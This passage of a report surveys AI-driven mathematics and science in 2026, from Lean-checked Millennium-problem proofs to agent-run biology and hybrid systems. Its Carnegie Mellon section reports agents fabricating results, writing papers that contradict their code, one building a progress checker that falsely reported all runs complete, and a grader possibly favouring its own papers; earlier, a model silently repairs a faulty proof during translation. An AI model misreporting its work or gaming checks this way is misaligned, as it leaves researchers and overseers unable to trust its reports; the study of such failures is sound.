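where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure (divided by the density), *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of the fluid, and the right side lists what causes it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, although viscosity tends to smooth it out. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would then have stopped describing one.

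OpenAI says it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. It shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its total energy finite. The terms in the equation grow very large but cancel almost exactly, leaving only a smooth force. The official problem allows such a force, so the result would settle the problem.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail what OpenAI's researchers and their AI agents each did. After hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, the researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they assigned some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents then solved a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers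 took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the rest.

The agents produced the mathematics. The successful group had roughly 10,000 of them running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

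The Lean version shows that the theorem is true, but it does not show that OpenAI's written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the difference with a school-level example. They gave Astra a faulty proof that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The faulty proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. They asked the model to turn this argument into Lean. It quietly found the right factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have thought the original argument was sound.

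Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the written paper claims to control a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean code needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem holds and do not say that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

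Mathematicians generally believe the result but have learned little from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford as saying it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result on 20 November, in a 79-page paper where the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, so this claim is much less secure than OpenAI's.

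### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A company representative said that about half the results had not been fully verified.

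The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. The company also revised 14 more. Together that is

17 / 722 ≈ 2.4%

which would be a good record for unreviewed work, except that it counts only what OpenAI found by itself in a day. The way the error spread is more worrying. When a model builds results on its own earlier results, one mistake can bring down several papers.

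Correctness is also only part of a result's value. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If his sample were typical, about 170 of the 722 would interest specialists. That would still be a very large amount of mathematics for one release, though one expert's quick reading of 30 papers supports only a rough estimate.

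### The Riemann Hypothesis

On the day he and Buckmaster published their fluid result, Alpöge also announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis says that wherever *ζ*(*s*) = 0, apart from the negative even integers, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from a standard estimate. For *x* above a few thousand, the gap must be smaller than

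√*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

People did more here than in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. But he credits Claude with one key step in particular, fixing the length of a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and he admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that it did not think the methods Claude was using would lead to a proof.

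Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how they checked the proof in about a day. The statement came from Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement and not an easier one that looked similar. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the whole proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This is much stronger evidence than AI companies usually offer, because outsiders did the checking and anyone can repeat it.

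unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately checked all 175,187 modules of the code. The proof also covers a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for the Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of related functions, but not the broader versions that mathematicians have proposed. By early December the theorem had been checked as well as almost any in mathematics, but no human fully understood why it was true.

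### Yang–Mills and theoretical physics

OpenAI's most important result in theoretical physics concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that it exists as a consistent mathematical object. On 26 October OpenAI said an unreleased model had proved this.

The company kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked five outside physicists to judge it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem. They published the code but not the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that nobody had explained the secrecy. Because the code is public, the secrecy casts little doubt on the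 theorem, but it stops other physicists from learning how the proof works.

Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone. It builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did in the 1980s, which faced no obvious obstacle but was extremely complicated. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the work by the 1990s. This is close to Amodei's argument that many discoveries require only more talented researchers, and here an AI seems to have done the work of those additional researchers.

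Witten also doubts that the proof will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. Solving the other half of the problem, called the mass gap, could help them better understand why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, but the new proof does not address it. Witten guesses that a solution is far off, since there is no unfinished programme like Balaban's for an AI to complete. He may be right, but similar guesses have been wrong this year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

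### Credit, and how much time the models saved

Alpöge and Buckmaster were working towards Navier–Stokes before OpenAI began. They had already shown that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and the rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about them. According to ETV Bharat, Buckmaster said OpenAI reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following with the help of Codex and Claude. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair proved the Euler result first, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that this leaves researchers unsure whether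 they can safely use such tools for unpublished work.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group to help review and release new results, but the group has no say over how fast the company pursues them.

Prize rules do not settle who deserves the credit either. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the money. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

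These disputes affect how much credit the models deserve, which, as with AlphaFold, depends on how many years they saved. That number varies widely between problems. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, so the gain there may be only a few years or less. For the Riemann Hypothesis, it could be almost nothing. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a proof written without AI with other mathematicians. They are still checking its 900 pages, and famous problems attract many mistaken proofs. If it is correct, a person solved the problem at about the same time as Claude. Yang–Mills is the clearest case of a large gain, since Balaban's programme had remained unfinished for decades.

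### How far mathematics resembles other sciences

The results are a serious problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that specialists should beat generalists. In mathematics, general-purpose models now far outperform specialized ones, perhaps because proofs in one area often need ideas from another. However, several of the general-purpose models are unreleased, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra training in mathematics they received.

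These results are weaker evidence against preferring tools to autonomous agents. Alpöge directed Claude himself, and a system that suggests steps to a mathematician could count as a tool under Aguirre's broad definition. The 10,000 agents that solved Navier–Stokes fit that definition much less well. None of these systems is necessarily general AI, either. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

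Mathematics also has all three features that Hassabis looks for in a problem: a vast space of possible proofs, a huge literature to learn from and, in Lean, a clear test of success. A model can make thousands of bad attempts and use up nothing but computing time. The 2026 results are therefore excellent evidence about fields where checking is fast and certain, but much weaker evidence about medicine. People had also chosen the question in almost all the prominent cases, often decades earlier.

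The practical benefits so far are small. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that progress in mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering, and in the long run it may. But mathematicians had for many years published results that assume the Riemann Hypothesis, so a proof mostly makes existing work secure. The mathematics magazine Plus says the Navier–Stokes result does not affect how engineers and forecasters use the equations. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced together with the Yang–Mills proof, might be more useful in practice. The hypothesis limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. Without it, faster methods may exist in areas such as computational biology, though someone would still have to find ones that work well in practice.

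Buckmaster thinks that a deeper understanding of Navier–Stokes could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. To build those models, engineers would need the ideas behind the proof, which a Lean certificate doesn't provide. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that OpenAI's paper could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

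## Laboratory and data-driven science done by general-purpose models

A proof checker can flag a wrong step in a model's proof within seconds, but an experiment takes much longer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of new battery materials. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a rough sign of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result. As a result, there is much less evidence that general-purpose models can do this kind of science than that they can do mathematics.

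### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google introduced the AI co-scientist, a group of agents that run on its general-purpose model Gemini 2.0. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some of the agents then read the literature and write hypotheses, others criticise them, and another holds a tournament in which hypotheses compete in simulated debates. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, as chess players do. If two hypotheses have ratings *A* and *B*, the expected chance that the first wins is

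1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*B* − *A*)/400</sup>)

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. The rating measures which hypothesis the agents find more convincing, not which one is true, so Google also needed laboratory tests.

One test was drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing compounds. The co-scientist suggested compounds against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose which suggestions to pursue, and laboratory scientists tried them on cancer cells. Several slowed the cells' growth, including KIRA6, an experimental compound that Google presented as a new candidate for the disease. However, many compounds that stop cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. The system also suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, but Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that these were already well known to act against fibrosis.

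In the best-known test, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how the same small pieces of DNA get into many different species of bacteria. The two researchers had spent about a decade studying these pieces, which help spread genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance. Their experiments had shown that the pieces attach to the tails of different viruses, but they had not yet published this. Within two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first.

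New Scientist then pointed out that the researchers had given the system a 2023 paper of their own that already described the pieces taking tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought the pieces could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The co-scientist may not have taken this supposed limit into account, which had held the researchers back. Penadés agreed that all the information had already been published, though in scattered places, and credited the system with putting it together.

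The co-scientist usefully put published facts together, which Penadés's team had failed to do for years, but it found no new evidence. Without the team's experiments, its top hypothesis would have been one of several plausible suggestions, and somebody would have had to spend time and money finding out which was right.

### Robin and macular degeneration

In May 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, introduced a system called Robin. It combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses experimental data. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people.

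Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and listed drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory. Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin then proposed an experiment on gene activity to explain the effect, and its analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.

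FutureHouse credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text of its report. Bisht and colleagues reply that people still specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, similarly classes both Robin and the AI co-scientist as agents overseen by human experts.

Robin supports the developers' case better than the co-scientist's answer about bacteria does, because Robin changed its proposals in response to new experiments. Ripasudil is already used in the eye, which could also help it reach patients sooner. But better debris clearance in a dish does not show that the drug would preserve anyone's sight.

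### Experiments run by robots

People did the bench work in the Robin project, but OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks automated much of theirs in a project they announced in February 2026. They aimed to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture that contains a cell's machinery but no living cells. GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

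Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction conditions, or about 6,000 a round. The cost of producing a standard fluorescent protein fell 40% below the benchmark, so a laboratory could make

1 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 1.67

times as much of it for the same money. People still handled reagents and improved the protocols.

GPT-5 learned from experimental results, but the problem was close to ideal for AI by Hassabis's criteria, with a huge number of possible recipes, plentiful data and a single number to minimise. Laboratories have also tuned reaction mixtures with optimisation software that contains no language model. Measuring what GPT-5's broad knowledge added would require testing such software with the same robots and the same number of trials.

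Anthropic has reported a similar success in designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. It says two of its general models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, achieved hit rates above 20% across 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. Rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Most of the targets were well-studied, which makes the results easier to compare with earlier work but makes it harder to know how the models would do on unfamiliar problems.

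### The enzyme that two groups found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. The company had set up a research group and its own laboratory that spring.

The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA and are already important tools in biotechnology. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, Anthropic asked Claude to look for interesting examples in a large database. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used roughly 210 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and reduced these to 20. That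 is only about

210,000,000 / 200,000 = 1,050

tokens for each enzyme, including everything the agents wrote, so they cannot have studied most of them closely.

One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for a reverse transcriptase was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic says nobody had recognised that it formed a system with the other two parts.

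The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, makes a good argument for using a general model here. Conventional software sorts sequences by features its designers chose beforehand, so it misses oddities they did not expect. Human experts can spot these, but they cannot read billions of sequences. The agents' session records show that Claude found ART by looking directly at the DNA and remarking on the repeats. Yoon and colleagues also identified signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA.

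Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned the claim. He told the New York Times that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The report, carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work.

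In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified their associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group did this by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. Mestre had used Anthropic's models constantly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. He is now ending the projects he ran with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

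Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first claim is compatible with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished. Outsiders cannot check the other two. The session records cannot rule out that Claude had learned from Mestre's drafts, since a model trained on them might still examine the DNA and comment on the repeats, but be more likely to look in the right place.

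If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found in less than a day something that an expert group had also considered worth years of study, which would be impressive. Mestre suspects, however, that what Claude gave Anthropic was partly a customer's own research. Even on Anthropic's account, biology may have gained little time from this discovery, since Mestre's group already had it and was writing it up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that, according to Amodei, a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The larger gain would come from repeating such a quick search on many other protein families.

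Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's first experiments, all carried out by human scientists, suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation. On the day of the announcement, Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism. By his account, CRISPR took about 25 years to get that far.

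### Fifteen open problems

These cases are all successes that developers chose to announce. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, is a better test. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. They believed that nobody had published these follow-ups and that good versions would deserve publication. One is to find how much noise a method for quantum computers can tolerate before it fails, and another is to find where a standard theory of plasmas stops matching detailed simulations. About half are open-ended like these, with no single score to improve.

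Lee and colleagues gave each problem to nine AI agents. The problems needed only computation, so the agents did not have to wait for a laboratory. Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the team could restart it up to five times. The agents knew in advance that their papers had to meet three conditions. A paper had to be honest, meaning that its claims matched the code and records behind it. It also had to include all the required material and reach the scientific standard set by the person who proposed the problem.

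None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check.

| Agent | Honesty questions passed | Papers passing all honesty questions | Other questions passed | Papers meeting every condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 83.6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 80.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 74.9% | 0 |
| Six others | 54–67% | 0 of 90 | 44–71% | 0 |

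The most common honesty failures were papers that did not match their code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check its progress against the schedule instead of the plan, and the program reported all 41 runs complete. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed the scientific targets but wrote the paper anyway instead of trying a different method. Lee and colleagues examined the working records of 64 submissions and found that checking was too lenient in 58.

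The zero is partly a product of strict grading. If an agent passes each question with probability *r*, and the questions are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability

*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same judgments, counts 2,376 honesty questions across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper. At GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 0.978 per question, the chance of a paper passing all 18 is 0.978<sup>18</sup> ≈ 0.67, close to its actual 11 out of 15. An agent can therefore be right about nearly every detail and still produce a flawed paper a third of the time. Some failures involved record-keeping, such as a missing time-stamped plan, but 83 of the papers missed their scientific targets, which is harder to excuse.

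GPT-6 Astra, the AI model with the best scores, also did the grading. Lee and colleagues compared its judgements with those of the scientists. The two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal, on 83% of the major weaknesses that the grading questions covered, and on 64% of the covered points about scientific quality. However, the scientists saw only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison cannot show whether Astra graded its own papers leniently. *Beyond fabrication* notes that Astra found no mismatches between its own papers and their code, but found them on 16% of the relevant questions for GPT-5.6 Sol and on 28% for Claude Opus 5.5. Favouritism would cast doubt on Astra's lead but not on the main result, since Astra failed all of its own papers.

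More importantly, no human team attempted the problems under the same rules. Many doctoral students would probably also fail a test that required a perfect answer to every question, but a student would be unlikely to invent results in most attempts.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) relied on human judges. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers about AI. They handled all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and those authors may have preferred their own approach. But the pattern, which agrees with the larger study, is that agents can carry out the technical work without producing research that an expert would accept.

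### Whether better models will be enough

Bisht and colleagues argue that such failures come from how developers build these systems, and that larger models and better software around them won't be enough. They object to systems meant to complete the whole cycle of discovery alone, but not to using AI as a "co-scientist" that leaves some of the work to people.

Some critics object that language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and most of the practical knowledge of the laboratory. They cite a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a specialized program on unpublished records of failed reactions. The program then predicted the right conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. A general model could learn from such records too, but only if laboratories kept and shared them.

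Bisht and colleagues also think that training models to give answers people like makes the models' ideas too similar. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers converged. This is a problem for Amodei's "country of geniuses", because a million copies of one model may have far fewer than a million different ideas. However, the AI co-scientist was valuable to Penadés because it connected facts that were already available, not because it had an unusual idea, and Bisht and colleagues accept that language models can make such connections.

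Their claim that models handle anomalies badly is weaker. They cite simulated experiments in which language models missed evidence against an existing hypothesis. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude did detect an anomaly in the ART case, though it had no favoured hypothesis to give up.

The Carnegie Mellon results are also some evidence that better models will help. In the same software, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the honesty questions and the later Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90%. If improvement continues at that rate, fabrication may soon stop being the main obstacle. Choosing worthwhile questions may remain an obstacle, but none of these tests measured how well models do this, because people supplied the questions.

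### Proposals, tests and benefits

Jedlička believes that humans can already limit their role in research largely to setting the objective, instructing the AI and supervising it. That describes the search for ART fairly well before the laboratory work began, but not research in general, because supervising the agents in the Carnegie Mellon study would have meant checking nearly every claim they made.

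The models are strongest at proposing ideas. Given a question and a large literature or database, they can now produce ideas that experts consider worth testing, sometimes the same ones the experts had already reached themselves. They can test ideas on their own only where software or robots can do the work, as in Ginkgo's laboratory. Elsewhere people have to do the experiments, so laboratory capacity remains the bottleneck.

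None of these results has yet benefited anyone outside research. Cheaper cell-free protein comes closest, because laboratories can use it immediately, but it is still an improvement in a research tool. KIRA6 and ripasudil have shown their new effects in cells, and no clinical trial has shown that either helps people with the diseases in question. The lack of wider benefits so far is only weak evidence of what the models will eventually achieve, since the oldest result dates only from 2025.

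## Systems that combine general and specialized AI

GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated laboratory formed a hybrid system, in which a general-purpose model works with specialized models, simulators or automatic checkers. Some of AI's best scientific results come from hybrids, so those results can't be credited to "narrow" or "general" AI alone.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring function. The function runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers being better. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

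1. It picks a program from its database, with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model suggests changes to the chosen program.
4. The scoring function tests the changed program.
5. The program and its score go into the database, which favours high scores but keeps a variety of approaches.

The language model can make many bad suggestions without doing much harm, because the scoring function exposes them.

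The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Programmers can apply such a method repeatedly to larger matrices. After *k* rounds, on matrices 4<sup>*k*</sup> numbers wide, the new method saves a share of the multiplications equal to

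1 − (48/49)<sup>*k*</sup>

or 2% for one round and about 19% for ten, when the matrices are more than a million numbers wide. The result matters more to mathematicians than to most users of computers. AlphaEvolve has also had a more practical success, a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

Over 15 rounds of changes, the language model turned a standard optimisation program into a much better one, which then found the 48 multiplications. A general-purpose model had built a specialized tool, as Hassabis and Amodei hope general AI will do on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that AlphaTensor, its earlier program built specifically for matrix multiplication, had improved on Strassen's 4 × 4 method only in binary arithmetic.

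People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring functions. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the mathematical problems AlphaEvolve made progress on and advised on how to pose them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

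### AlphaProof

AlphaProof's network proposes the steps of a proof, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and AlphaZero's learning algorithm trains the network on what succeeds. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof's training.

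AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The blog Engineer News (2026) reports that a successor called AlphaProof Nexus has solved nine open Erdős problems.

AlphaEvolve uses language models as they are and gives them feedback only through the prompt. AlphaProof started from a pre-trained language model, but further training turned it into a narrow system that works only in Lean. AlphaProof's success is evidence that a language model is a useful starting point for a narrow system.

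### Biomni

In Biomni, an agent developed mainly at Stanford University, a general-purpose model directs specialized software. To build it, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Biomni*, 2025) had a language model read recent papers from 25 fields of biology and list the tools and databases that researchers used. Human experts then checked the tools. The final collection contained 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

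A scientist asks a question in ordinary language. The agent selects the resources that seem relevant, writes a plan, and carries it out by writing and running code. It revises the plan as results come in. In tests on eight kinds of research task, it typically took 6 to 24 steps and used no more than four of the specialized tools.

Jure Leskovec, who leads the project, told Stanford University (2026) that an agent without tools is like a carpenter who can talk but has no tools. In AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), he asked why anyone would have AI write new research tools when good ones already exist. Hassabis similarly expects that a future general system would run AlphaFold instead of replacing it.

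The journal *Science* published the Biomni paper in July 2026. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the agent designed a complete procedure for copying a piece of DNA, and that the procedure worked the first time researchers followed it. That was a single demonstration. Biomni can also produce plausible but wrong results, so a scientist has to check its work.

### Models of one field's data

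Some domain models, known as foundation models, can do many tasks in their field. The company EvolutionaryScale trained one such model, ESM3, to fill in hidden parts of billions of proteins. ESM3 represents a protein's sequence, structure and function together, so a biologist can specify some of these and have the model generate the rest. The company used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

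Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life. This one skill has several uses. For example, to estimate whether a mutation is harmful, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two versions of a gene:

log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative result means the mutation looks unlike anything that has tended to survive evolution. Evo 2 can also write new DNA. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome is more focused. Kohli describes it as a model that predicts how a change in human DNA affects many of the processes that regulate genes.

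C2S-Scale started as Gemma, Google's family of open language models. Its developers turned measurements of each cell into a "cell sentence", a list of gene names with the most active genes first. *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B*, a summary of the research, says they trained it on more than 50 million cells along with biological text. The model then predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when some interferon, an immune signal, was present. This prediction is still a long way from a treatment, but Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, report that experiments in living cells confirmed it.

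All four models are broader than AlphaFold 2 because each can do many tasks, but none works outside its field. C2S-Scale is the hardest to classify because it started from a model with general language training. A fair test of what that training added would compare C2S-Scale with an identical network trained only on the cell data.

Breadth, skill and autonomy describe these systems better than the words "narrow" and "general". The placements below are rough, although Scripps AI Enablement also rates Biomni as semi-autonomous.

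| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Any problem whose solutions a program can score | Beat the best known result on about 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems | High within a run, towards a score that people wrote |
| AlphaProof | Mathematics written in Lean | Silver-medal standard, with AlphaGeometry 2 | High within a proof, for a statement it receives |
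| Biomni | Most kinds of biomedical data analysis | Close to experts on some tasks, weak on others | Medium: it plans and runs the analysis, and a scientist checks it |
| ESM3 | Many tasks with proteins | Can design working proteins | Very low |
| Evo 2 | Many tasks with DNA from any species | Useful predictions without training for each task | Very low |
| AlphaGenome | Many effects of changes in human DNA | More accurate than earlier tools, by its developers' account | Very low |
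| C2S-Scale | Many tasks with data on single cells | One notable prediction confirmed in cells | Very low |

### Which part deserves the credit

Researchers use ablation to find out what each part of a system contributes. They remove or replace one part, run the system again, and see how much worse it does. For a hybrid, the obvious measures are

credit to the general part = score of both − score of the specialized part alone

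credit to the specialized part = score of both − score of the general part alone

When credit is measured by removing one part at a time, the shares can add up to more than 100%. AlphaEvolve's scoring function has nothing to score without proposed programs, and a language model without the function has no reliable way to tell which proposals are best. If neither part scores above zero alone, removing either one loses the whole result, so each gets 100% of the credit. For AlphaFold 2, the shares add up to too little, because its team had solved most difficulties twice and removing one solution changed little.

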